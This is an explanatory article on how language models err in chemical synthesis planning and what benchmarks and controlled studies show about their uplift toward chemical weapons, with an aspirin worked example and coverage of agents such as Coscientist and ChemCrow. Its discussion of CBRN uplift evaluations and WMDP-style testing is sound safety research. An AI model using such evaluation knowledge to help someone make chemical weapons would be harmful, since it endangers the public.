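# Language model errors in chemical synthesis and the evidence on chemical weapons uplift

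## How a chemical is made and what uplift means

Large language models are programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and then generate new text. Chemists use them to plan how to make a compound, write laboratory procedures and, with the right software, direct laboratory equipment. The models also make mistakes, such as naming unsuitable substances, miscalculating amounts and proposing series of reactions that no laboratory could carry out.

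The next questions are how often models get chemistry wrong and how much is known about whether they help people make chemical weapons. The answers are connected, since a wrong instruction may stop a person who cannot recognise the error, but evidence on one does not settle the other. A model can add nothing to what a search engine already offers even if it scores well on chemistry, and a model that errs often may still help somebody who would otherwise have given up.

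### From target to finished compound

A chemist who wants to make a compound needs a synthesis route, the ordered series of reactions that turns available starting materials into the target. Chemists usually find one by working backwards, which they call retrosynthesis. They pick simpler molecules that could combine to give the target, then do the same for each of those, until every molecule left is one that a supplier sells. An early choice affects the cost, safety and difficulty of everything after it, as Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *ReTRACE*, which describes a route-planning system built around a language model.

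A wrong route often looks complete. Its starting materials may all be available to buy even though one of its reactions does not work, and Xie and colleagues report that many of the routes their system completed contained such steps. A wrong route may also present several reactions as one step. *Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tests models that work with chemistry software, gives this as an example of a perfectly formatted answer with faulty chemistry.

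Each reaction on the route then needs reagents (the substances that bring it about) and conditions, such as the solvent, temperature and time. A wrong instruction might name a reagent that reacts with a different part of the molecule, or the right reagent at a temperature that destroys the product. Such answers are hard to grade because several sets of conditions may work. Liu and colleagues accept an answer only if every component matches the published record and the temperature is within 10 °C of it, so some answers they mark wrong might work in the laboratory. The records also contain errors. Liu and colleagues found thousands of entries in the Open Reaction Database, a public collection of reactions, that label palladium, a metal catalyst, as a solvent.

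The chemist then converts the proportions in which molecules react into grams and millilitres. An instruction is wrong if it confuses the two or calls for too little of one ingredient.

Running the reaction means mixing the ingredients in the right order and at the right speed, heating or cooling them, and knowing when to stop. Written procedures seldom record all of this. Much of what they leave out is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Bad instructions at this stage often omit a necessary step, such as cooling before a reaction that gives off heat.

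The reaction produces a mixture. Purification separates the product from leftover ingredients, by-products and solvent. A procedure that omits this step, or that washes the product away with the impurities, fails even though the reaction worked. Finally, the chemist confirms the product's identity, for example by measuring its melting point or how it absorbs light. An instruction that gives the wrong expected value could lead someone to keep a failed product or throw away a good one.

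Predicting products, planning routes, choosing conditions and predicting yields are different tasks, and skill at one does not guarantee skill at another. *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation* (Kumar, Kumar and Lagun, 2026), a review of the literature up to September 2026, separates these tasks because failure has different consequences in each.

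### A worked example: aspirin

Aspirin forms when salicylic acid reacts with acetic anhydride, which attaches a small group of atoms to each molecule of salicylic acid. Each molecule of salicylic acid becomes one molecule of aspirin, which is heavier because of the added atoms.

Chemists count molecules in moles. A mole is a fixed, very large number of molecules, and the molar mass is what one mole weighs: 138.12 g for salicylic acid and 180.16 g for aspirin. The usual procedure has acetic anhydride to spare, so the salicylic acid runs out first and sets a ceiling on the product. For 2.00 g of salicylic acid:

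- 2.00 g ÷ 138.12 g/mol = 0.0145 mol, or 14.5 mmol
- 14.5 mmol of aspirin × 180.16 g/mol = 2.61 g at most

The yield is the amount of product obtained as a percentage of that maximum, which here is 2.61 g. If a student obtains 2.00 g of pure, dry aspirin, the yield is 2.00 ÷ 2.61, or 77%. A model that wrongly treats the maximum mass of product as equal to the starting mass would report 100%, and the student would not know that 0.61 g had been lost. With 2.30 g of aspirin, the same error would give 115%, which suggests contamination, although the true yield is a good 88%.

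The false rule can also give a usable answer by accident. At a yield of 77%, making 10 g of aspirin takes about 10 g of salicylic acid. Because wrong reasoning does not always make an experiment fail, a count of wrong answers is only a rough guide to what would fail in a laboratory.

People make mistakes in the same calculations. In a sample student report from Houston Community College, 2.0 g of salicylic acid gave 3.029 g of crude product, more than the possible maximum of 2.61 g of aspirin. The excess was probably water and leftover ingredients. After purification, the product weighed 2.169 g. The report then rounds 0.0145 mol down to 0.014 mol, which lowers the calculated maximum to 2.52 g and raises the yield from 83% to 86%. Weighing alone also doesn't establish what the powder is. Teaching notes from Vernier, a maker of school laboratory equipment, compare a sample's melting point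 of 132.6 °C with the accepted 135 °C for the pure compound.

### Five kinds of error

Most faults in written chemistry fall under one of five headings.

| Kind of error | What is wrong with the instruction | Example with aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong structure | It describes a molecule other than the intended one, or one that cannot exist | The added group of atoms sits on the wrong oxygen atom |
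| Wrong reagent or conditions | The substance, solvent, temperature or time does not bring about the intended reaction | Methanol replaces acetic anhydride and gives the main component of oil of wintergreen |
| Wrong quantity | The arithmetic or the proportions are off | 2.00 g counts as a full yield |
| Unworkable route | At least one reaction cannot happen, or the reactions do not connect | Benzene turns into aspirin in a single reaction |
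| Omitted step | A necessary action is missing | Nobody purifies the product, and unreacted salicylic acid stays in it |

Structural errors often begin with notation. Models mostly read and write molecules as SMILES, which represents a molecule as a line of characters (ethanol is CCO). *A Scientific Reasoning Model for Organic Synthesis Procedure Generation* (2025) shows one general-purpose model, Qwen3-Max, getting stuck in repetitive reasoning as it tries to identify a ring in a SMILES string. Another, Phi-4-reasoning, invented the chemical change, which is more an error of chemistry than of structure. Kumar and colleagues point out that a string can follow all the rules of the notation and still break atom balance, so that atoms appear or vanish between the two sides of a reaction.

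Some measured error rates are high. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025) checked the individual steps of routes from several models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found only 29 to 37% of the steps valid. The failures were invalid structures, invalid reactions and bookkeeping errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely wrote an invalid structure but more often failed to track which molecules the route still had to account for. The figures for these 2025 models have dated quickly. When GPT-6.2 Astra controlled the chemistry software in the study by Xie and colleagues, the first-choice routes passed a chemistry audit for 97.9% of 190 targets. The tasks and scoring differ and the newer model had tools, so the gap doesn't measure progress in the models alone. Even a low error rate per step can add up over a long route.

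Omitted steps are harder to quantify. *oMeBench* (2025) is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) that covers reaction mechanisms, which are chemists' accounts of which bonds break and form, and in what order. Skipped steps made up 20.8% of the errors there. But these were steps in an explanation, so the figure does not measure how often a model would leave a wash or a cooling period out of a laboratory procedure. That kind of omission would matter to someone carrying out the procedure.

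### What the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits

The Chemical Weapons Convention supplies the legal definition of a chemical weapon. The treaty prohibits its member states from developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, keeping, transferring or using chemical weapons, according to *Chemical Weapons Convention*, an overview from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty. States must also enforce the ban on people and companies within their jurisdiction and destroy any stockpiles they hold. The treaty text in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article I General Obligations* also forbids helping or encouraging anyone else to do what the treaty prohibits. Three lists, called schedules, name toxic chemicals and precursors (chemicals from which others can be made) that are subject to declaration and inspection. Under what OPCW's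 *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls the general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical or precursor intended for weapons purposes counts as a chemical weapon, even if no schedule names it. Ordinary industrial chemicals can therefore fall under the ban, depending on their intended use.

### Uplift and the comparison group

Uplift is the gain in what a person can do with a model over what the same person could do with other public tools, usually the internet. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, use nearly the same definition for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They add that seeing a model produce harmful output is not enough to measure it. For a given task and a given group of people, one simple measure is a subtraction:

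uplift = share who succeed with the model − share who succeed with public tools alone

Suppose 60 of 100 students with access to a model manage to make aspirin. To calculate the uplift, we also need to know how many similar students succeed without the model. If 55 of 100 succeed with a search engine and a textbook, the uplift is 5 percentage points. If only 20 do, it is 40 points. If 70 do, it is minus 10 points, because the model misled more students than it helped.

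The comparison group is necessary because nobody can do the same task for the first time twice, once with the model and once without. Researchers use a second group to stand in for the missing attempt, and they assign people to the groups at random so that the groups start out alike. A correct answer from the model proves only capability, since the person may already have known the answer, may have been able to find it quickly elsewhere, or may be unable to use it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) likewise notes that a high benchmark score does not imply that the model's users will do better on real tasks. For example, Gupta and colleagues found that, by one measure, the models gave expert-level instructions in all four weapons domains, but the study confirmed a material gain for users only in the radiological domain.

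*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* objects that the word "uplift" presumes an improvement before anyone has measured one, and notes that organisations use it for different things. The UK AI Safety Institute has used it for help to people with harmful aims, and OpenAI has used it for changes in performance from one version of a model to the next. OpenAI's comparison involves no human participants, so a reader who meets the term in a developer's report has to check what the developer compared with what.

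It is also getting harder to keep the baseline group from using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, warns that search engines now build AI into their results and that participants in this group can use a chatbot at home after hours. If the model being tested does help, either kind of AI use makes the measured uplift too small.

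### Knowledge, planning and execution

It also matters whether a study tests people's knowledge, planning or execution. Knowledge means answering a question correctly, such as giving the molar mass of aspirin. Planning means combining many such answers into one procedure in which the route, amounts, equipment and order of work fit together. Execution means doing the work at the bench, including deciding what to do when a flask cracks or a powder doesn't dissolve.

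Most evidence about models in chemistry concerns knowledge and planning, which are far cheaper to test than laboratory work. Kumar and colleagues give the least weight to a model reproducing answers already on record. Checks of atom balance and structure count for more, followed by expert judgement of whole routes, new experiments that the model has influenced, and finally results that an independent laboratory has repeated. The study by Gupta and colleagues would fall in the middle of this ranking. It has the comparison groups needed to measure uplift, but no one carried out the written plans, and experts instead graded them and estimated each one's chance of success.

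Physical work can reveal problems that are not apparent in a written plan. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes volunteers who followed a laboratory protocol with or without an AI system. The system invented details about the specific equipment the volunteers were using, which caused substantial confusion. Volunteers without the system still completed most of the protocol, which left little room for it to improve results.

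## Benchmarks, from written questions to measured reactions

Most chemistry benchmarks compare a model's answer with a written source, such as an answer key, a journal article or a patent. A few compare it with the result of running the reaction in a laboratory. Scores on the two kinds can differ widely. Claude Opus 5 scored 96% on one set of questions about molecules, but when the same researchers asked it whether real reactions had worked, it was right 62 to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

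### Choosing among four answers

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of 4,157 questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, each with four possible answers. The benchmark is now mostly of historical interest. Its chemistry part, WMDP-Chem, has 408 questions, according to *ICCU* (2026), a paper on making models forget hazardous knowledge.

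The questions come close to dangerous knowledge without containing it, so a score is only indirect evidence that a model has that knowledge. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at least two experts from different organisations checked each one, and the team removed any that an expert flagged as sensitive. To check how well scores indicate dangerous knowledge, Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish. The two models they tested did about as well on those as on the public ones. Li and colleagues describe no similar check for chemistry.

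In their experiments the models did not write out an answer. A program took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model rated most probable, so a model that knew nothing would still get about 25%. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, then:

score = k + (1 − k) ÷ 4

A score of 70% would mean that the model could answer 60% of the questions correctly without guessing and guessed right on a quarter of the rest. If it could rule out some of the wrong options before guessing, the share it could answer without guessing was below 60%.

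Multiple-choice questions are also easier because they list the correct answer. Someone asked whether table salt, water, methanol or acetic anhydride turns salicylic acid into aspirin could choose correctly just by vaguely remembering that the name had "acetic" in it. To make aspirin, the same person would have to think of acetic anhydride without a prompt and know how much to use, when to add it and how to purify the product, none of which the score measures.

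Li and colleagues similarly argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but that a model with a high score may still be unable to put its knowledge together in the right order. The argument about low scores is weaker now that many models can search the web for information they lack. High scores have also become harder to interpret, because anyone has been able to download the questions since 2024 and newer models may have been trained on them.

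*ChemExplain* (Chen, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is a newer multiple-choice benchmark that is harder to pass by elimination. Its 1,180 questions come from 383 journal articles. Each question shows a molecule or a reaction, describes an effect chemists observed, and offers four explanations, each based on a different part of the drawing. For example, a question in this style (not from the benchmark) might describe the vinegar smell of old aspirin tablets and ask which part of the molecule is responsible. All four options would name a part that aspirin has. The right one is the group of atoms that came from acetic anhydride, because moisture slowly splits it off as acetic acid.

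GPT-5.4 scored highest with 78.6%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 78.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 78.0%, but the differences are not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues also removed the drawings from a subset of 600 questions and left the text unchanged. The scores of the three models they tested this way fell from 74.0–78.5% to 20.5–24.5%, slightly worse than guessing, so the models could infer almost nothing about the answers from the wording of the options.

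Eight chemists answered the same 600 questions and averaged 73.3%. This average does not show that the models are better chemists, because the questions cover catalysis, materials, medicinal chemistry and other fields, and one of the eight scored 94.1% on questions from his own field. Chen and colleagues use the human score to indicate how hard the questions are, not to compare chemists with models.

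GPT-5.4 got 140 of the 600 questions wrong. It misread the drawing in 10 cases and lacked some of the necessary chemical knowledge in 30. In the other 100, it described the relevant features correctly and applied plausible chemistry, but picked the wrong feature as the main cause. When Chen and colleagues supplied the features and the background chemistry, most of the misreadings and knowledge gaps disappeared, but the model still picked the wrong cause in most of the 100 cases. A few of these may be disagreements with the answer key. However, at least five of the eight chemists chose the official answer for 94% of the questions, and wrong causes made up the same share of the model's errors on questions where the chemists strongly agreed as they did overall.

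Misidentifying the cause of a failed experiment is a serious error because it leads the experimenter to change the wrong thing. But *ChemExplain* provides little evidence about laboratory conditions, since only 51 of its questions are about why a structure needs particular reaction conditions. GPT-5.4 answered 68.6% of these correctly, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 78.4% correctly, a difference of five questions.

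### Writing the answer out

GPT-5 scored 77.4% on all of *ChemExplain* but 21.5% on *ChemInsight* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2026), where it had to write its own answers. Hu, Zou and colleagues wrote 203 questions, mainly on organic chemistry, and made sure that nobody could look up the answers in a search engine or a chemistry database. These questions are also harder than those in *ChemExplain* and cover different material, so the lack of answer options explains only some of the gap.

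The questions come in 50 bundles. In 23 of the bundles each question builds on earlier ones, much as steps do in a research problem, and a model earns extra "depth" points for getting through the whole bundle:

depth points = 2 × points earned in the bundle × sin³(π × share completed ÷ 2)

Under this formula, a model that completes half of a bundle gets only about 18% of the available depth points. The scores also somewhat understate performance. Hu and colleagues divide the total by twice the number of points in the entire benchmark, but by their own definition only the 23 linked bundles can earn depth points, so a perfect model would score below 100%.

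Gemini 3 Pro did best of the models, with 27.8% of the ordinary points and a depth score of 10.7%. The study's human "domain experts", who were chemistry majors at leading universities, got 36.3% of the ordinary points. Working chemists might do better.

The most common weakness was in writing structures. Many questions ask for a molecule as a SMILES string, and how well the models did this accounts for about 82% of the variation in their total scores. Gemini 3 Pro earned 20.2% of the points for working out a structure and 54.8% of those for calculating and counting, although only 17 points were available for the latter. Hu and colleagues also set 50 simple questions, each testing one skill. Given a compound's common name, the models wrote the correct SMILES 29.4 to 56.6% of the time. Using names instead of SMILES does not avoid the problem, because the models gave the correct systematic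 name only 44.5 to 78.8% of the time. They were much better at stating a compound's properties, and the models that reason before answering got about 90% right.

The grading is strict. A program accepts a structure only if it matches the reference exactly, so an answer with one misplaced atom loses as many points as one that is entirely wrong. A second language model grades the prose answers. It is instructed to give zero points to any answer that introduces an idea found in neither the question nor the reference, even if the idea is chemically correct. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 27.8% therefore probably understates how much of the chemistry it got right. All ten models in the study date from 2025.

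### Questions about molecules and results from a laboratory

Newer models read SMILES very well, which is a different skill from writing it. In *onepot-Bench 0*, Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) tested 13 models from six companies on ChemAbacus, a set of 800 questions that each give a SMILES string and ask for one property of the molecule. The set has 100 questions for each of eight properties, such as molecular weight, the number of rings and the functional groups (the groups of atoms that largely determine how a molecule reacts). The molecules range from small to large biological ones, and 20 in each hundred were chosen for being especially awkward. The models had to answer without any software.

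Claude Opus 5 averaged 95.9% at its highest reasoning setting, and a combination of Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 averaged 96.4%. GPT-5.5 reached 92.5%, DeepSeek V4 Flash 79.4%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, 48.8%. Scores generally rose with more reasoning, from 92.0% at the lowest setting to 95.9% at the highest for Opus 5, and from 86.9% to 92.5% for GPT-5.5.

Molecular weight is the most important property for calculating quantities, because it numerically equals the molar mass used in the aspirin calculation. At their highest settings, Opus 5 got all 100 molecular weights right, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 99. Haiku 4.5 got 23. Wang and colleagues accept any answer within 1% of the true value, or 178.4 to 182.0 for aspirin. An error of that size would change a yield of 77% by less than one percentage point.

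Some of the lower scores may not reflect errors in chemistry. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 65% on hydrogen bond donors (atoms that can share a hydrogen with a neighbouring molecule) at every reasoning setting, while GPT-5.5 scored 98 to 100%. A shortfall this consistent could mean that the newer model counts donors by a different rule.

The answers in the second set, SynthBench, come from experiments. Onepot AI, where all three authors work, is building an automated laboratory that makes small molecules. For each of eight common types of reaction, Wang and colleagues chose 40 of the company's attempts that had produced the target molecule and 40 that had not. They gave the models the starting materials, the target and the conditions, including the catalyst, solvent, temperature and time, and asked whether the reaction had worked. They ran this test on 12 of the 13 models.

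For comparison, they trained a logistic regression on the company's own data. This simple statistical method estimates the chance of success from a weighted sum of a few features of the reaction. It beat every model in seven of the eight reaction types.

| Reaction type | Best language model | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Amide coupling | 74% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 81% |
| Buchwald-Hartwig coupling | 70% (Claude Opus 5) | 68% |
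| Chan-Lam coupling | 60% (Claude Fable 5) | 68% |
| N-alkylation | 72% (Claude Opus 5) | 76% |
| Suzuki-Miyaura coupling | 56% (Claude Opus 5) | 73% |
| Thiourea synthesis | 74% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 79% |
| Urea synthesis | 71% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 84% |
| Van Leusen reaction | 74% (Claude Opus 5) | 76% |
| Average of all eight | 65% (Claude Opus 5) | 76% |

The table overstates how well the language models did, because each row shows the best of 24 runs (several models ran at three reasoning settings) and some of those best results will have been due to luck. Even so, a model comes out ahead only once, by 70% to 68%, a difference of about two of the 80 reactions.

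Most models did worse than the table suggests. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 52% at every setting, Kimi K2.6 averaged 53%, and Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 50%. Only the larger Claude models and the two Gemini models averaged significantly above chance.

Extra reasoning did not improve scores here, although it had on ChemAbacus. Opus 5 averaged 65% at its lowest reasoning setting, 64% at the middle one and 62% at the highest, and GPT-5.5 fell from 56% to 53%. With 640 reactions, the margin of error on each average is about plus or minus four points, so these figures do not show that reasoning makes predictions worse. They do suggest that the models lacked something more reasoning could not supply. Wang and colleagues think the models lacked knowledge of how particular molecules behave in particular reactions, because chemists can seldom work out from theory alone whether a reaction will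 succeed.

Most of the models outside the Claude family were too optimistic. Half of the reactions had failed, so a model that predicted success every time would score 50%, and all the OpenAI models scored 50% on Suzuki-Miyaura couplings at every setting. One likely reason is that chemists mostly publish reactions that work, so the literature that models learn from contains few failures. Kumar and colleagues cite a figure of 97.5% for ReactionT5, a specialised model that predicts the products of reactions in published records, but naming the product of a reaction that worked does not test whether a model can recognise one that will fail.

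Wang and colleagues also tested whether models could pick the better catalyst. They used 95 pairs of Suzuki-Miyaura reactions that were identical except for the catalyst, with one reaction in each pair that had worked and one that had not. No model did significantly better than chance. This test is the closest the benchmark comes to an error rate for reagents, but the set is small, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and can reveal only a large advantage over chance. A model would need about 57 correct answers, or 60%, to pass the usual test of significance, and one with a true accuracy of 55% would usually fall short.

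### Is the comparison with the baseline fair?

Wang and colleagues trained the baseline on data from the laboratory whose results it had to predict, and the language models saw none of this data. This gave the baseline an advantage because it could learn local facts, such as that one type of starting material often fails on the company's equipment or that a certain catalyst seldom works under the company's standard conditions. A chemist newly arrived from another laboratory would also lack this local knowledge.

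Wang and colleagues also do not report how much training data they used or how they kept it separate from the test reactions. If the two sets contained very similar reactions, such as the same pair of molecules under slightly different conditions, the baseline could have scored well partly through memorisation. A fairer comparison would give the language models a few dozen results from the same laboratory before the test. Without that comparison, the gap between 65 and 76% might come from the language models' poor chemical judgement, their lack of results from that laboratory, or both.

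These objections do not affect the comparison with chance, because GPT-5.6 Sol's 52% does not depend on the baseline. The more modest finding, that most of these models could barely tell the laboratory's successes from its failures, is therefore better supported than the finding that they did worse than simple statistics.

Wang and colleagues don't report how well chemists do on the same reactions, which would be useful to know. They also defined success as a sufficient amount of the target molecule, and other laboratories may define it differently. A company that sells compounds could count a reaction that gives little product as a failure, even if it would be good enough for somebody who needs very little.

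The even split between successes and failures makes guessing easy to detect, but real projects seldom have one. If 80% of the reactions a chemist tries are well-tested ones that work, a model that always predicts success will be right 80% of the time, but its advice will be useless because it never warns of the other 20%. Accuracy on SynthBench measures how well a model separates reactions that work from those that fail, not how often a user who follows its advice will succeed.

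Onepot AI keeps the reactions private, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training, which is an advantage over benchmarks built from published papers. But nobody outside the company can check the labels or try a different baseline. The company also has an interest in the result, because its business depends on the value of private laboratory data, and Wang and colleagues conclude that further progress will require such data. This interest is not evidence of bias, but an independent laboratory should repeat the test.

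Finally, the models tested date from the summer of 2026 or earlier and do not include GPT-6.2 Astra, which controlled the chemistry software in the study by Xie and colleagues. The newer Claude model, Opus 5, scored only slightly higher than Opus 4.8 (65% at best, against 62%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than GPT-5.5. These two comparisons show no strong upward trend, but they are too few to rule out a large improvement in later models.

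### Written procedures

SynthBench gives the model reaction conditions to judge. Planning an experiment also requires writing those conditions, along with the amounts, the order of work and the purification. *A Scientific Reasoning Model for Organic Synthesis Procedure Generation* tests whether models can write such procedures for reactions from patents. The researchers gave each model the equation of a reaction and compared the procedure it wrote with the one in the patent. They trained their own model, QFANG, on patents up to July 2023 and tested it on later ones.

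Similarity of wording was a poor measure, because two procedures can describe the same work in different words, and a reagent whose name differs by a few letters can ruin the reaction. The researchers therefore had GPT-5 grade each procedure out of 100, with up to 40 points for the reaction itself and the proportions of the ingredients, 30 for stopping the reaction and purifying the product, 20 for solvents and reagents, and 10 for safety.

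They also gave GPT-5 some procedures whose quality they already knew:

| Procedure | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Patent procedure with harmless changes, such as a synonym for a solvent | 90.5 |
| QFANG | 78.2 |
| GPT-5, shown three similar reactions with their procedures | 67.8 |
| Patent procedure with two important steps in the wrong order | 39.7 |
| Patent procedure with one nonsensical reagent | 39.1 |
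| Patent procedure with both faults | 26.8 |

A single serious error lowers a procedure's score by about 50 points, so GPT-5's average of 67.8 does not mean that a third of each procedure was wrong. If every procedure were either as good as the reworded patent or spoiled by one nonsensical reagent, that average would mean that 44% of GPT-5's procedures were spoiled, and QFANG's average of 78.2 would mean 24%. The actual faults were surely more varied, with many small ones and fewer that ruined a procedure, but the calculation gives an idea of how common serious errors might be.

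The scores may not measure chemical skill accurately. GPT-5 is both one of the models tested and the judge, and it may favour its own style or miss its own mistakes. Models also lose points for departing from a format that laboratory machines can read, which has nothing to do with chemistry. The researchers found inconsistent proportions and incomplete purification steps in some of the patents used as references, so a model could lose points for improving on them. On the other hand, GPT-5 had three similar procedures to copy from, which is more help than a chatbot gets when someone asks for a procedure without supplying examples.

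The study does not report separate error rates for reagents, quantities and missing steps, but it does identify one weakness in how QFANG handles quantities. During training, no rule checked that an ingredient's mass agreed with its number of moles, and the researchers list this as a possible improvement. In the aspirin example, a procedure could therefore call for "2.00 g (20 mmol)" of salicylic acid, although 2.00 g is 14.5 mmol, and QFANG's training would not have specifically penalised the contradiction. A careful reader can catch such an error with a calculator. ChemAbacus suggests that the strongest models now make few mistakes in molar masses, but it does not test whether they use them correctly throughout a procedure.

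### Written routes

Models score far lower when they have to write a complete route. *Reinforced Reasoning for End-to-End Retrosynthetic Planning* (2026) tested chemistry models and general models, including GLM-5, Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on RetroBench, a set of targets with published routes. Each model had one attempt without extra training, and the best score was 1.9%.

Part of the reason is that one bad step spoils a route, so the probabilities of each step being valid multiply. In the 2025 test mentioned in the previous section, only 29 to 37% of the steps in models' routes were valid. If each step has a 35% chance of being valid and errors are independent, all the steps in a four-step route will be valid in 0.35⁴ = 1.5% of cases. This is close to 1.9% partly by luck, since the tests used different models, targets and rules. Modest progress on single steps can also greatly increase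 the share of whole routes that are valid. At 95% per step, 81% of four-step routes and 60% of ten-step routes would be valid.

The rest of the explanation is the scoring. The study attributes the low scores partly to the models not knowing RetroBench's data or which starting materials it allows. A model might stop at a compound that any supplier sells and still fail because that compound is not on the benchmark's list. The published route is also usually not the only one. *DeepRetro* (2025), which describes a route planner that combines a language model with chemical checks, notes that a model may suggest a valid and useful reaction that fails an exact-match test because its ingredients differ from those on record. The share of routes that would fail in a laboratory is therefore unknown, but it is probably lower than the 98% that failed this test.

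Other studies use looser rules that accept more than one answer. The most common rule counts a target as solved when every branch of the route ends in a compound that can be bought, even if the route is impractical. *RetroPlanner* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) therefore also considers whether each reaction is plausible, what the starting materials cost, and whether simulating the reactions forwards produces the target. *Solvent* (2026), which tests newer models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, requires every step of a route to pass two separate checks. To limit costs, it tests some of the models on a fixed subset of 400 targets.

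Checking each step with a second program avoids the need for an exact match, but it adds that program's own mistakes. *Rachel* (2026) describes software that lets a general-purpose model build a route decision by decision, and compares the results with routes that a model writes directly. On 58 targets for which every method had found a complete route, two reaction-prediction programs supported a larger share of the steps from Rachel than of those the model had written directly. But in a set of 24 long routes from Rachel, averaging nearly 13 steps each, both programs listed the intended product among their ten most likely products for only 67 of 308 steps. The other 241 steps may be wrong, or they may be reactions that were rare in the programs' training data, and a chemist would have to run them to find out.

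## Chemistry agents and the errors that tools leave

A chemistry agent is a language model that can use tools on its own, such as databases, reaction predictors, web search or laboratory robots. Good tools can remove most errors in arithmetic and notation, but they are less effective against errors of judgement, and some tools give wrong answers themselves.

### How an agent works

Many agents run in a loop called ReAct, which Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024) describe in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, their paper on an early agent called ChemCrow. The model receives a task and a list of tools with descriptions. It writes a short plan, names one tool, writes the input for it and stops. An ordinary program then runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The model reads the result, revises its plan and calls another tool, repeating these steps until it writes a final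 answer.

Suppose a student asks an agent how much aspirin can be made from 2.00 g of salicylic acid. The model writes a SMILES string for each compound and passes both to a tool that calculates molar masses. The tool returns 138.12 and 180.16 g/mol, and a second tool uses these to calculate a maximum yield of 2.61 g. If the model leaves a bracket out of one of the strings, the first tool returns an error message and the model can try again.

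But if the model leaves an oxygen atom out of salicylic acid, the string describes benzoic acid, a real compound with a molar mass of 122.12 g/mol, so no error message appears. The agent then calculates 2.00 ÷ 122.12 × 180.16 = 2.95 g, which is wrong even though every tool worked correctly. A lookup of the structure by name would have prevented the mistake, but it runs only if the model calls it.

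Tools can catch some errors of all five kinds:

| Kind of error | How a tool could catch it | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong structure | A structure checker rejects molecules that cannot exist | A real molecule that is not the intended one |
| Wrong reagent or conditions | A reaction predictor shows that methanol does not give aspirin | A bad temperature, if the predictor ignores temperature |
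| Wrong quantity | A calculator does the arithmetic | Correct arithmetic on the wrong proportions |
| Unworkable route | A reaction predictor tests each step | A reaction that the predictor wrongly accepts |
| Omitted step | Robot software rejects a procedure it cannot run | A missing wash, if the robot can run without it |

Omitted steps are probably the hardest to catch, because most tools check what the model wrote and not what it left out.

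### Coscientist

Two teams independently built the first well-known chemistry agents, Coscientist and ChemCrow, in 2023. Both used GPT-4, so their scores are now mostly of historical interest.

In Coscientist, GPT-4 could search the web, run code, look up equipment manuals and send instructions to laboratory hardware. Its developers tested the web search separately. They asked several models for detailed instructions for making seven ordinary compounds: paracetamol, aspirin, ibuprofen, nitroaniline, phenolphthalein, ethyl acetate and benzoic acid. They scored the answers from 1 to 5:

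- 5: very detailed and chemically accurate
- 4: detailed and accurate, but without quantities
- 3: correct chemistry, but no step-by-step procedure
- 2: extremely vague or unfeasible
- 1: incorrect, or not what the instructions asked for

GPT-4 with web search scored 5 in every trial for paracetamol, aspirin, nitroaniline and phenolphthalein. It was the only system to reach 3 for ibuprofen, which every model without search got wrong. The most obvious reaction for making nitroaniline gives a mixture with very little of the intended product, and GPT-4 was the only model without search that sometimes avoided it. But GPT-4 with search scored lower than some of the models without it on ethyl acetate and benzoic acid, possibly because those compounds are so common that the models could already describe their synthesis without searching.

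The developers counted any score of 3 or more as a success, so an answer could pass without giving quantities or even a procedure. They acknowledged that the grading was subjective. Because they compared models only with one another, the test does not measure uplift.

Coscientist also carried out a Suzuki coupling and a Sonogashira coupling, two standard reactions for joining two carbon-containing molecules. The developers supplied a plate of ready-made solutions, and the agent looked up the conditions, chose the correct ingredients, calculated the volumes and wrote the code for a liquid-handling robot. The agent got the name of a command for the heating module wrong, consulted the manual, corrected the code and ran it. People moved the plates by hand but made none of the decisions. Analysis of the mixtures found both products.

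The error message from the heating module made that mistake easy to fix. In another experiment, the agent wrote code for a remotely operated laboratory to analyse a caffeine sample. The code ran successfully, but an air bubble entered the instrument along with the sample, which checking the code would not have revealed.

### ChemCrow

ChemCrow had a wider choice of tools, which fell into four groups:

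| Group | What the tools do |
|---|---|
| General | Search the web, search scientific papers, run Python code, ask the user a question |
| Molecules | Convert names to SMILES or registry numbers, calculate weights, find prices, compare molecules, suggest variations, check patents, identify functional groups |
| Safety | Check for controlled chemicals, check for explosives, summarise hazards |
| Reactions | Classify a reaction, predict its product, plan a route, run a synthesis on a robot |

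Bran and colleagues count 18 tools, although their paper describes 19. Several target known weaknesses of GPT-4, which could not reliably multiply two five-digit numbers or convert a compound's systematic name into its structure.

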